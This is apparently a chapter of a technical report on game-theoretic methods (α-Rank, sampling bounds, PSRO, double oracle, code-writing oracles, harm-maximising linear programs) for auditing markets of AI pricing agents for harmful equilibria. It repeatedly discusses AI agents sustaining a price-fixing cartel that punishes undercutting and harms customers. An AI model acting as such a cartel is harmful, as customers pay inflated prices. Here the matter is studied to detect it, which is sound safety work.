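Omidshafiei and colleagues designed a method called α-Rank for games like this. As Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, set it out, each player has its own population of m agents, who nearly always share one strategy. Now and then an agent switches to another strategy at random. The other agents in its population tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, and a parameter α controls how strongly they respond to the difference. If mutations are rare enough, the new strategy either takes over its population or dies out before the next one appears. When the new strategy earns Δ more than the old, the probability that it takes over is

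(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

or 1/m if Δ is zero. These probabilities define a random process that moves from one pure profile to another, and α-Rank scores each profile by the share of time that the process spends there in the long run. The analyst repeats the calculation with different values of α until the ranking is stable.

The process has exactly one long-run distribution, so analysts don't have to choose between equilibria. If play cycles, the distribution divides the time among several profiles. In rock-paper-scissors, each move gets a third. The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of pure profiles, whereas no known algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium that quickly in every game. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to 56 snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero taken during training, and a snapshot from 86% of the way through ranked fifth, ahead of several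 later ones. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies the method to games that unfold over time.

The scores can mislead in a search for harm, though. Suppose the two-price game has m = 50 and α = 0.1, the values in the paper's small examples. At High/High, an agent that switches to Low earns 1 less, and Low takes over with a probability of about 0.07%. At Low/Low, an agent that switches to High earns 2 less, and High takes over with a probability of about 0.001%. The formula implies that the process spends e^(−(m−1)α) = e^(−4.9) times as long at High/High as at Low/Low, or less than 1% as long. Raising α makes this ratio even smaller.

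α-Rank therefore gives almost all the weight to the equilibrium that does customers no harm. But a process that starts at High/High will go through about 1,400 mutations, on average, before one takes over, and the model assumes that mutations are very rare. Two pricing agents that start there could stay for as long as anyone uses them. A low score shows that an equilibrium is rare over an unlimited future, and an analyst should not use it to strike a harmful equilibrium off the list.

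### False equilibria and missed ones

Sampling error can add equilibria to the table or remove them. Suppose undercutting in the two-price game truly paid 4.05 instead of 3, so that High/High was not an equilibrium. If the simulated payoffs happened to average 3.98, the table would wrongly show High/High as an equilibrium, called a spurious equilibrium. The opposite error is worse for safety. If undercutting truly paid 3.95 but the runs averaged 4.02, the table would omit a real and harmful equilibrium.

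Precision is the share of reported equilibria that are real, and recall is the share of real equilibria that the analysis reports. Wellman and colleagues counted spurious equilibria in 100 random auction games with 27 pure profiles each. They found many with 100 runs per profile, and the number fell steadily as they increased the runs to 1,000.

The remedy is to accept every profile whose estimated regret is small, not just zero. Suppose that every estimated payoff is within ε of the true one. A player's regret is the difference between two payoffs, so its estimate can be off by at most 2ε. A true equilibrium has zero regret, so its estimated regret is at most 2ε. Any profile with an estimated regret of at most 2ε has a true regret of at most 4ε. These bounds also hold for mixed profiles, because their payoffs are averages of entries in the table.

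*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) describes this result as perfect recall with approximately perfect precision. The list contains every true equilibrium, and any false entry is still an approximate equilibrium.

How useful the second half of the guarantee is depends on ε. With ε = 0.1, the estimate rules out one agent pricing Low and the other High, because that profile has a regret of 2. If both agents price High with the same probability q, the regret is q(2 − 3q) when q is below 2/3 and (1 − q)(3q − 2) when it is above. This regret never exceeds 1/3, so all of these mixtures are within the 4ε limit of 0.4, and the guarantee can't be used to tell which of them are close to a real equilibrium.

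### How many runs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, use it to derive the number of runs needed per profile:

m = c² ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

Here c is the width of the range in which a payoff can vary from run to run, N is the number of payoffs in the table, and δ is the accepted probability that any estimate is off by more than ε.

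The two-price game has four payoffs to estimate, one for each combination of a player's price and its rival's price. If each payoff can vary over a range of 4, the target error is 0.1 and the accepted failure probability is 5%, the formula gives 16 × ln(160) / 0.02, or about 4,060 runs per profile. The three distinct profiles therefore need about 12,200 runs in total. Doubling the number of payoffs, N, would add only 14% to the runs per profile, because N appears inside a logarithm. Cutting the error to 0.01, which would help to distinguish the mixtures, would multiply the runs by 100.

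That many runs would be trivial for a toy game but not for a realistic one. A single run of the supply-chain tournament took seven hours of processor time, so 4,060 runs of one profile would have taken more than three years on one processor. Wellman's group reduced the number of runs needed by up to half by correcting for consumer demand, which varied a lot between runs and affected profits. They estimated the effect of demand on profits and adjusted each strategy's average for the demand it had happened to face.

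Hoeffding's formula allows for the largest variance possible within the payoffs' range. Cousins and colleagues also use Bennett's inequality, which accounts for the actual variance. If the payoffs in the two-price game had a variance of 0.25, about 390 runs per profile would be enough. In practice the analyst must estimate the variance from the same runs, which somewhat raises the number of runs needed.

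Even these bounds are loose. Wellman and colleagues simulated a small auction with two bidders, who each bid 30% or 70%, and ran each profile only 20 times. The bound guaranteed an error of at most 5.6, which is useless for payoffs between 1.7 and 5.7, but the largest actual error was 0.25.

An alternative, the bootstrap, draws new samples at random from the existing runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the regret each time. For the mixture in which each bidder bids 30% with probability 0.35, the average regret over 50 resamples was 0.24, compared with a true regret of 0.01. The bootstrap often gives realistic estimates but offers no guarantee. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that it can be too optimistic when the data are skewed or contain outliers, and rare disasters produce such data.

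The survey mistakenly calls this mixture the only symmetric equilibrium of the estimated game. Both bidding 30% is also an equilibrium, since each bidder earns 5.50 and would earn only 4.20 by switching. Both bidding 70% is another, since each earns 2.66 and would earn only 1.96 by switching. The bidders earn about twice as much in the 30% equilibrium as in the 70% one, and the seller's revenue would also differ.

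### Putting limits on harm

Cousins and colleagues show that the same reasoning works for any quantity that changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in the payoffs. For regret the multiple is 2, and for the players' average payoff it is 1, so if every payoff is within ε of its true value, the average is too. Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' payoffs together and takes a root, is an exception because a tiny error in a payoff close to zero can change the result a great deal.

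Harm to customers can't be calculated from the shops' payoffs, so the simulator has to record it separately. Adding a harm score to the table for each of the three profiles raises N, the number of values to estimate, from 4 to 7. If harm also varies over a range of 4, the required runs increase from about 4,060 to about 4,510.

This gives good estimates of the harm at any chosen profile, but not of the harm at the worst equilibrium. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues point out that the worst equilibrium of the estimated game can be arbitrarily better or worse than that of the true game, however small ε is, and that the price of anarchy is hard to estimate for the same reason. In the version where undercutting truly pays 4.05, the only equilibrium is Low/Low, so the harm at the worst equilibrium is 0. An error of 0.07 in one payoff can make High/High look like an equilibrium, which raises the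 estimate of that harm to 6.

The analyst can still draw a one-sided conclusion. Every true equilibrium is among the profiles with an estimated regret of at most 2ε. If none of these profiles has an estimated harm above the limit minus ε, then, with the chosen level of confidence, no equilibrium of the true restricted game exceeds the limit. To cover approximate equilibria with a regret of up to γ, the analyst checks all profiles with an estimated regret of at most 2ε + γ. The opposite conclusion is weaker, because a harmful profile on the original list may have a true regret of up to 4ε and so may not be an equilibrium. This asymmetry suits a safety check, because the method may raise false alarms but will rarely miss a real equilibrium within the table.

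### Spending fewer runs

Areyan Viqueria and colleagues save runs by sampling in rounds and pruning, or ceasing to simulate, some profiles between rounds. The method of Cousins and colleagues prunes a profile once its payoffs are accurate enough. A profile can also be pruned if its regret is clearly too large for an equilibrium. In the two-price game, the profile with different prices could be pruned after several hundred runs instead of 4,060.

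Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022) used a small example in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* to show a flaw in the original rule for pruning by regret. A player has two strategies, truly worth 2 and 1, and the target error ε is 0.2. The rule stops sampling the worse strategy early, when its estimated value is 1.45. Later simulations put the better strategy at 1.8. The estimated gap is now 0.35, which is less than 2ε (0.4), so the method counts the worse strategy as an approximate equilibrium. Any strategy counted this way should have a true regret of at most 0.8, but this one has a true regret of 1.

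Mishra and colleagues fixed the rule by requiring a larger gap before pruning a profile. They tested it on random zero-sum games with 40 strategies per player. When the target error was small, their methods used over 50% fewer simulation runs than pruning by accuracy alone when searching for pure equilibria, and over 40% fewer when the search included mixed equilibria.

Pruning by regret can make harm scores unreliable, because it leaves only rough estimates for the profiles it drops, and a mixed equilibrium can still produce those profiles. In the mixed equilibrium of the two-price game, the shops charge different prices with probability 4/9, so a rough harm score for that outcome would distort the equilibrium's overall harm score. Pruning by accuracy avoids this problem if the harm scores must also meet the accuracy target.

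### Strategies outside the table

All these guarantees are about how close the estimated payoffs are to the true payoffs for the strategies in the table. A million runs per profile would make those estimates almost exact but would give no information about strategies outside the table.

Adding a strategy gives each player another way to deviate, so the regret of an existing profile can rise but never fall. In the three-bidder auction, Wellman and colleagues also simulated a bidder at 40%. Against two rivals at 30%, it earned 50.5, less than the 51.5 it would get by bidding 30%, so all three bidding 30% remained an equilibrium. They had first estimated the 40% bidder's payoff as 47.9 by averaging the payoffs at 30% and 50%, so interpolating across even a small gap in the table is risky. The example does not include a bid of 20% or a rule that reacts to prices in earlier auctions, and either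 might be a profitable deviation from the equilibrium.

Adding a strategy can also add equilibria. When undercutting pays 5, a table that lists only the fixed prices Low and High leaves out the cartel described earlier, and running more simulations will only make the analyst more confident that Low/Low is the only equilibrium. Many analysts therefore now train new strategies against the current solution and add them to the list.

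## Adding new strategies by training responses

The usual way to lengthen the list is to look for a strategy that does well against the current solution. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) did this for a robot that tries to cross a room without being seen by hidden sensors, which an opponent places. The room has too many routes to list, but a standard route planner can quickly find the best one against any given mixture of sensor placements. Game theorists call a program that returns a best response to any given mixture, as this planner does, an oracle.

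The algorithm is called double oracle because each of the two players has an oracle. It starts with one arbitrary strategy per player and repeats three steps.

1. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game.
2. For each player, find a best response to the other's part of that equilibrium, searching all strategies and not just the listed ones.
3. Add these responses to the lists, or stop if both were already there.

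*Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2022) uses a zero-sum game small enough to work through by hand. The table gives the payoff of the player who chooses the row, and the other player loses the same amount.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Both players start with only A. The best response to A is C, which earns 3, so C joins both lists. C beats A, so both players choose C in the new restricted game. The best response to C is B, which earns 2. B joins the lists and beats both A and C, so both players choose B. The best response to B is B itself, so the algorithm stops.

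Each round also sets an upper limit on how much a player can guarantee itself. If the opponent always plays A, no strategy earns more than 3, so nobody can guarantee more than 3. This limit falls to 2 in the next round and to 0 in the last. By symmetry, the lower limit rises from −3 to −2 to 0. In large games, analysts stop when the two limits are close enough.

On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, double oracle solved the game in 30 rounds and 18 seconds. Solving the whole game at once took almost two and a half hours, partly because the software ran short of memory. McMahan and colleagues attribute the speedup to the strategies that double oracle never adds, such as routes that take the robot far out of its way.

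### Policy-space response oracles

A route planner works because the robot's map is known, but nobody has a planner for a market full of AI agents. Reinforcement learning can instead find an approximate best response by trial and error. Wellman and colleagues credit this step to Julian Schvartzman and Wellman, who used it in 2009 to find bidding strategies for simulated trading that outperformed the best hand-written ones.

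*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a general method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which trains neural networks as the new strategies. The analyst chooses a rule, called the meta-strategy solver, that sets the mixture of opponents these networks train against.

```
give each player one starting policy, such as random play
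simulate the starting profile and record the payoffs
repeat:
    apply the meta-strategy solver to the payoff table
        to get a mixture over each player's listed policies
    for each player:
        create a new policy
        for many episodes:
            draw the other players' policies from their mixtures
            play, then adjust only the new policy to earn more
    stop if no new policy gains more than a small tolerance,
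        or if the budget has run out
    add the new policies to the lists
    simulate every profile that contains a new policy
        and add its payoffs to the table
```

The training step is called the response oracle. Because the other players' policies stay fixed during training, any standard reinforcement learning method works. The agent being trained faces opponents newly sampled from the mixture in each episode, so it has to do well against the mixture as a whole.

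The last step is to update the payoff table by simulating the new profiles. If two players have ten policies each and both gain one, the table grows from 100 profiles to 121, so 21 need simulating. With three such players, the number is 331.

The original pseudocode has no stopping test and runs for a chosen number of rounds. Double oracle compares the new policy's payoff with the player's payoff in the current mixture, which makes sense as a test if the mixture is an equilibrium of the table. Some solvers instead pick a mixture that is good to train against but not expected to be stable. To test for stopping with these solvers, the analyst has to compute a separate candidate equilibrium from the table and train responses to it.

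Training all the agents together would be simpler than using the table, but each agent can adapt to the habits of its training partner and do worse with others. Lanctot and colleagues tested this by training pairs of agents to play laser tag, repeating the training with different random seeds, and then pairing agents from different runs. The average total score fell by 34% on the smallest map, from 30.4 to 20.0, and by 72% on the largest. For agents trained with a parallel approximation of PSRO, it fell by only 5.5% and 15%.

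This matters for a safety analysis because deployed agents will often meet agents they did not train with. An outcome that appears only between training partners may poorly predict what happens in the market.

### Choosing the opponents

Double oracle is PSRO with a Nash equilibrium as the training mixture. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, each meant to fix some weakness.

| Solver | Opponents in training | What it is meant to fix |
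|---|---|---|
| Latest policy (self-play) | Only the newest policy | The cost of a payoff table, which it does not need |
| Nash | An equilibrium of the table | The cycling that self-play is prone to |
| Uniform | All listed policies equally | Overfitting to one equilibrium |
| Projected replicator | A mixture found by replicator dynamics, with a minimum share for every policy | Overfitting, and sudden changes of opponent between rounds |
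| α-Rank | Policies weighted by α-Rank's long-run shares | The difficulty of computing a Nash equilibrium and choosing among several |
| Correlated equilibrium | A joint distribution over the players' policies | The same difficulty, and the assumption that players randomise independently |

Lanctot and colleagues argue that a policy trained to respond to a Nash equilibrium can be too specialised. The equilibrium may give no weight to most of the strategies on the list, so the new policy is not trained against them and may play badly if it meets them. When a game has several equilibria, the new policy is also specialised to whichever one the solver returned.

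The uniform solver avoids this but can be slow. In the three-strategy game above, after C joins A on the list, C is again the best response to an equal mixture of the two. It earns 1.5, while B earns 1.05, so the round adds no new strategy. If the solver counts C twice, C's share rises to 2/3 and B becomes the best response, one round later than with the Nash solver.

Projected replicator dynamics is a compromise. It runs the replicator rule from the previous section in small steps. If a step takes any policy's share below a set minimum, the algorithm moves to the nearest mixture in which every policy has at least that share. The minimum is γ divided by the number of policies, so with γ = 0.4 and ten policies, each policy keeps at least 4%. Lanctot and colleagues got the lowest regret with γ = 0.4 in experiments on Leduc, a simplified poker game.

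The α-Rank and correlated solvers are meant for games that are not zero-sum. Wellman and colleagues trace them to work by Paul Muller and others in 2020 and by Luke Marris and others in 2021, whose version is called joint PSRO (JPSRO). The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities, so standard software can find one quickly. But the oracle step is harder, because the analyst needs a best response for each recommendation a player might receive.

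Researchers can easily misjudge which solver is best. Wang and colleagues point out that much earlier work used each solver both to choose the training opponents and to pick the final profile whose regret the researchers reported. In their three-strategy game, the uniform solver appears to beat the Nash solver in the early rounds even though both have found exactly the same strategies. The difference comes entirely from the profile each solver picks for evaluation. When they evaluated projected replicator dynamics and Nash the same way in Leduc poker, projected replicator dynamics kept a small advantage, much smaller than the mismatched comparison suggested.

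### What is guaranteed

With a finite number of strategies, exact payoffs, exact best responses and a Nash solver, the loop must end at an equilibrium of the full game. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives the argument. Because there are only finitely many strategies to add, some round eventually adds none, and then no player has a profitable deviation anywhere in the game. The same argument works for more than two players and for games that are not zero-sum.

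The guarantee is more useful in some games than in others. In a two-player zero-sum game, linear programming solves each restricted game quickly, and each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so it hardly matters to the players which one the loop finds, though it may matter to outsiders. In other games, the restricted equilibria are harder to compute and their payoffs can differ greatly, and the guarantee covers only the equilibrium at which the loop stopped.

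Trained oracles weaken the guarantee further. If training always produces a policy within η of the best possible payoff, and the loop stops when the gain is at most τ, the regret of the final profile is at most η + τ. But η is unknown for neural networks, and if training misses a profitable deviation that exists, the result looks just like an equilibrium.

In Lanctot and colleagues' poker experiments, regret fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. A rival method based on fictitious play eventually reached a lower regret in the two-player game, although PSRO won more against fixed opponents. They could measure regret only because Leduc poker is small enough to compute exact best responses. In larger games, researchers often pool the strategies from all their training runs and check whether any of them would be a profitable deviation. Wang and colleagues tried this shortcut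 on a game whose true regret they knew. Some profiles with high true regret looked nearly stable, and the solvers ranked differently than they did by true regret.

A weak oracle can cause the search to report a harmful equilibrium that a better-trained agent would deviate from, or to accept a harmless profile and stop before reaching a harmful one.

### Progress can stall

Even with perfect oracles, regret need not fall steadily as the list of strategies grows. Wellman and colleagues show this with a symmetric game of four strategies. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 respectively, whatever the opponent does. Strategy 4 earns 4 against strategy 1, 6 against 2, 8 against 3 and 4 against itself.

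| Strategies listed | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Payoff each | Payoff from switching to 4 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 2/2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3/3 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

An analyst who stopped after three strategies would have a worse approximation than after one, because of the order in which the strategies were added. Double oracle would have added strategy 4 right after strategy 1, as the best response to it, and would then have finished.

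Wang and colleagues recommend tracking the smallest regret of any profile that uses only listed strategies, since adding a strategy can never increase it. In this game it goes 3, 3, 3, 0, so it shows no progress until the last step. Finding it also takes a lot of computation, because each profile the analyst considers needs its own best-response calculation.

In other games, double oracle itself is very slow. In one from Zhang and Sandholm, two players each name a whole number from 0 up to some maximum. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. If both players start with only 0, double oracle adds 1 as the best response, then 2, then 3, up to the maximum. The regret is 2 in every round until the last, when it drops to 0. If the players write their numbers as 20 binary digits, the game has a short description but over a million strategies, and double oracle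 has to add nearly all of them. Zhang and Sandholm prove a similar result for a game that is not zero-sum, assuming an unfavourable starting point and unfavourable choices among equilibria. They also note that in practice the algorithm usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that no solver can avoid this problem if it uses only the payoffs in the current table. For any such solver, any starting strategy and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which PSRO, even with exact best responses, either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy, which takes at least N − 1 additions. The theorem covers the Nash, uniform, projected replicator and α-Rank solvers. A different solver could finish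 some of these games in a few rounds, but it would need payoffs for strategies that nobody has found yet.

Their method, Global PSRO, gets some of this information by trying several additions before choosing one. In each round it takes the usual solver's mixture and several random mixtures of the listed policies, and trains a response to each. It then estimates how exploitable the list would be with each response added. A list's exploitability is the lowest that any mixture of its policies could achieve against all possible opponents, and a mixture's exploitability is the average of the two players' regrets. The method keeps the response that gives the lowest estimate, along with the strongest opponent it found while estimating it. To save computing time, a single network learns all the responses, with the opponents' mixture as an extra input.

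Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of additions for one family of the worst-case games. If the equilibrium uses a single strategy, the bound approaches four as the number of candidate responses grows, regardless of how many strategies the game has.

They also compared the methods on four card and dice games, giving each method the same amount of simulated play. The largest game was a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. After about 154 million steps, the estimated exploitability there was 0.046 for Global PSRO, 0.178 for PSRO with α-Rank, 0.193 with Nash, 0.230 with the uniform solver and 0.366 with projected replicator dynamics. The best competing method of any kind reached 0.132. In Kuhn poker, a very small game, the Nash solver was slightly better than Global PSRO.

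Projected replicator dynamics came last here but had a small edge in Wang and colleagues' poker tests, so I doubt any one solver is best everywhere. Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to two-player zero-sum games because their measure of a good list is much harder to compute in other games. Most of the games in a search for harmful equilibria are not two-player zero-sum games.

### A run that stops at Low/Low

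Suppose we run PSRO on the two-price game, with Low as the only starting policy for both agents. The table has one entry, a payoff of 2 each, so the solver returns Low. The oracle then trains a new policy against a rival that always prices Low. Against that rival, Low earns 2 and High earns 0, so the new policy also prices Low. It gains nothing over the existing policy, so the loop stops with a regret of zero.

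The answer is correct, since Low/Low is an equilibrium of the full game as well as the table. But High was never added to the table, so High/High, the equilibrium that harms customers most, was never simulated.

The solvers compared above can only mix policies already on the list, so if the list contains only Low, every one of them returns Low.

Starting from a random policy, as Lanctot and colleagues did, doesn't help either. If the policy prices High half the time, Low earns 2.5 against it and High earns only 2, so the oracle adds Low. Low then earns more than the random policy against both listed policies, so the restricted equilibrium is Low/Low and the loop stops in the same place. Only a starting policy that prices High more than 2/3 of the time leads to High/High. An analyst who restarts the search ten times from policies that price High about half the time will get Low/Low every time,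 because all ten runs start below that threshold. The agreement between runs therefore offers little reassurance.

Convergence establishes only that one profile is an equilibrium. Even with a perfect oracle, zero regret at a harmless profile is not evidence that the game has no harmful equilibrium.

The cartel in the repeated game, which punishes any price cut by pricing Low forever, is even harder to find. Suppose undercutting pays 5 and the list starts with "always Low" and "always High". In the restricted equilibrium both price Low, and the best response to that is to price Low every day. The cartel's rule would earn 0 on the first day instead of 2, so the oracle doesn't produce it. Training against "always High" doesn't produce it either, because the best response is to undercut every day. Neither policy on the list reacts to what its opponent does, so threatening to punish price cuts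 has no effect on them.

The search could still find the cartel by accident, because a network trained only against Low prices never practices responding to High ones, so its response to a High price is arbitrary. It is more reliable to add reactive rules to the starting list by hand, or to train some policies for a goal other than their own payoff, so that the search is aimed at finding harmful outcomes.

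### Strategies written as programs

A neural network doesn't show why it chooses a price. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the PSRO loop but has a language model write each new strategy as a computer program. The prompt contains an instruction to write a best response, the rules of the game, the required program format, and either the current opponents' source code or a summary of how they play.

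The oracle has three versions, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. The simplest uses the model's first draft. Another tests the draft against the current mixture and, if the draft loses, has the model revise it up to ten times. The most elaborate uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that produces many variants of a program and keeps building on those that score best.

The test games were 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and 100 hands of Leduc poker. In rock-paper-scissors, no opponent can beat a player who always randomises, on average, but that player doesn't profit from an opponent's habits, so a strong player has to detect patterns. Hennes and colleagues tested the final mixtures of strategies against 43 programs from past rock-paper-scissors competitions and three fixed poker strategies. The table gives the average score and the worst average loss to any single opponent.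 In rock-paper-scissors, the first-draft version worked from summaries of its opponents, and the version with revisions worked from their code.

| Oracle | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Rock-paper-scissors: worst loss | Poker: average | Poker: worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Up to ten revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
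| Reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

The programs did far better than the neural networks in both games, but the comparison may make them look better than they are. In rock-paper-scissors the networks did worse than random play, which would average about zero, so something probably went wrong in their training. The worst loss also differs from regret because it covers only the opponents in the test, and in poker there were only three. A stronger opponent might exploit a weakness that none of the tested opponents did.

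The prompt needed to include information about the opponents. When Hennes and colleagues left it out, the first-draft programs still averaged 135 in rock-paper-scissors, but their worst loss rose to 614. The model may have learned good general strategies from its training data, but it could not defend against the current mixture without a description of it.

Reading the programs' code explains some of their behaviour. The best poker program estimates how often its opponent folds and uses this to calculate the expected profit from a raise. It bluffs constantly against an opponent that always folds, because its own cards then don't affect the expected profit. If the opponent always calls, it raises only with strong hands.

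Code is useful to a safety analyst mainly because it can reveal threats that agents never carry out. If two agents price High every day, the payoff table shows 4 for each, whether they would do so regardless of the rival's price or do so because each would punish a price cut. In a program, the punishment is a visible condition, such as "if the rival priced Low yesterday, price Low for 30 days". The analyst can delete that condition, rerun the simulation and check whether undercutting is now profitable. To find such a threat in a neural network, the analyst would have to guess which price histories might trigger it and test them one by one.

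Readable code can still be hard to understand. The best rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next move and weights each one by the fifth power of its recent score. Every line is clear, but the program's next move would be hard to predict without running it. Hennes and colleagues also warn that the results depend on the model and the prompt, that repeated model calls can be expensive, and that the method may not scale to games with very complex observations, such as StarCraft. Both of their test games are zero-sum, so they did not test whether a language model asked for a best response would write code that follows a cartel's rule.

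## Finding the worst equilibrium instead of any equilibrium

In the two-price game, PSRO stopped at Low/Low because an agent that switched to High alone would have lost money. PSRO is designed to find any equilibrium, so an analyst who wants the most harmful one has to steer the search towards harm by changing where it starts, which equilibrium its solver returns, or what its new policies learn to maximise.

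### Many starting points

The simplest change is to repeat the search from many starting policies that differ in ways that matter to the game. In the repeated version where undercutting pays 5, suppose each agent prices High on the first day and afterwards remembers only yesterday's prices. Of the 16 possible rules, four keep both prices High every day and make undercutting unprofitable, provided the discount factor is at least 1/2. All four price High after a day when both agents did, and Low after a day when only the rival priced Low. They differ only in what they do after the agent itself priced Low. If the analyst draws one rule at random and gives it to both agents, one run in four starts in a cartel and stays there when the agents are trained for profit, whereas a run that starts from a fixed price never starts in a cartel.

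Restarts also let the analyst bound the share of starting points that lead to a harmful equilibrium. If that share is p, the chance that k independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^k. Since 0.99^300 is just under 5%, 300 runs that find no harmful equilibrium give 95% confidence that p is below 1%. But p depends on how the analyst draws the starting policies, and it can be zero even in a game that has a harmful equilibrium.

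Another option is a diversity bonus, an extra reward for a new policy that differs from those already on the list. In the one-round game, a bonus of more than 2 for choosing an unlisted price would add High to the list. But with a hundred possible prices, the same bonus would reward dozens of harmless prices just as much. Yao, Liu and colleagues prove in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that a population that is more diverse by earlier measures is not necessarily closer to an equilibrium. They propose a better measure, but it is designed to help approximate an equilibrium, and a diverse list can still lack the harmful policies.

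### The most harmful correlated equilibrium

Once the list contains several equilibria, the solver determines which one the analyst sees. For correlated equilibria, the analyst can ask for the worst one directly. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, and so is the average harm, so the task is a linear program:

```
maximise    the sum over all joint actions a of  p(a) × harm(a)

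subject to  p(a) ≥ 0 for every a, and all the p(a) add up to 1

            for every player i and every two of its actions s and t:
            the sum, over all a in which i plays s, of
            p(a) × [i's payoff at a − i's payoff if it plays t instead] ≥ 0
```

The last condition means that a player told to play s gains nothing by playing t. In the two-price game, write HL for "A prices High, B prices Low", and so on. The program becomes

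```
maximise    6 p(HH) + 2 p(HL) + 2 p(LH)

A told High:   p(HH) − 2 p(HL) ≥ 0
A told Low:  2 p(LL) −   p(LH) ≥ 0
B told High:   p(HH) − 2 p(LH) ≥ 0
B told Low:  2 p(LL) −   p(HL) ≥ 0
```

with the probabilities adding up to 1. The answer is p(HH) = 1, with a harm of 6. If different prices did the most damage, say a harm of 10, the answer would be the mixed equilibrium, with an average harm of 64/9, or about 7.1. Replicator dynamics would almost never find that equilibrium from a random start.

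For coarse correlated equilibria, the program needs only one condition for each player and each fixed action that player might commit to. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that either program runs in time polynomial in the number of joint actions. With two players and ten policies each, the program for correlated equilibria has 100 probabilities and 180 incentive conditions, which standard software can handle easily. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players.

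Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the program's answer is an upper limit on the harm of any Nash equilibrium in the table, though the limit may be too high. Suppose the only harmful outcome is A pricing Low while B prices High, with a harm of 10. The program returns a plan with an average harm of 20/7, about 2.86, while the worst Nash equilibrium has an average harm of 2.22. An analyst who doubts that the agents share a signal would treat the difference as a possible false alarm.

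The limit can also account for sampling error. If payoffs are accurate to within ε, the analyst can allow the same 2ε tolerance as in the regret test by replacing the zero on the right-hand side with −2ε times the probability that the player hears s. The program stays linear. If the harm scores are also accurate to within ε, adding ε to the answer gives a limit that holds for every equilibrium of the true restricted game.

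The program can serve as the solver inside PSRO. Each new policy then trains for its own payoff against the most harmful plan. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) proves that a similar loop, whose solver selects equilibria by evenness instead of harm, converges to a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium of the full game. The final equilibrium need not be the worst in the full game. If the list contains only Low, the program, like the other solvers, can only return Low.

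### Changing what new policies learn to maximise

The analyst can get High onto the list by changing the goal of training. *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2024) keeps the PSRO loop but lets new policies maximise something other than their own payoff. It compares five response objectives for two players. Below, u is the payoff of the policy being trained, v is the other player's payoff, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The last column applies each objective to a policy training against Low in the two-price game.

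| Objective | Formula | When High beats Low |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | u | Never |
| Nash product | αu + (1 − α)uv | Never |
| Social welfare | αu + (1 − α)v | When α is below 1/3 |
| Social equity | αu − (1 − α)\|u − v\| | Never |
| Minimise the opponent | αu − (1 − α)v | Never |

Only the social welfare objective can bring in High, because a shop that prices High loses all the customers to its rival, which then earns 3 instead of 2. Searching for what is good for the shops would therefore reveal what is worst for their customers. Searching for ways to hurt the rival would not reveal it, because the customers being harmed are not players. The analyst has to choose an objective that includes the harm they are looking for.

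The new policy can instead maximise its own payoff plus λ times customer harm. Against a rival that prices Low, Low scores 2 + 0 = 2 and High scores 0 + 2λ, so High enters the list once λ exceeds 1. Completing the table with the ordinary payoffs then shows both pure equilibria, Low/Low and High/High.

The threshold is the payoff that the agent gives up divided by the harm it adds, which here is 2/2 = 1. In a new game nobody knows this ratio in advance, so an analyst would try a range of values for λ. No value is large enough if one agent acting alone does no harm. For example, if customers suffered no harm when the prices differed, High would score 0 against Low for every λ. The analyst could then train both agents together to maximise harm. They would reach High/High, and a separate test would show that neither agent gains by changing its price alone.

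Wang and Wellman tested their objectives in two settings, starting with a bargaining game. Two players take turns proposing how to divide several types of items. Each has private values for the items and a fallback payoff if the talks fail, and delay reduces the value of a deal. They combined five solvers with three objectives (own payoff, Nash product and social welfare), using 15 random seeds, and compared the resulting lists by the same solution concepts. Both changed objectives raised the total payoff whichever solver they used. They also tried social equity with the Nash solver. With that solver, the equilibria had these average payoffs:

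| Objective | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
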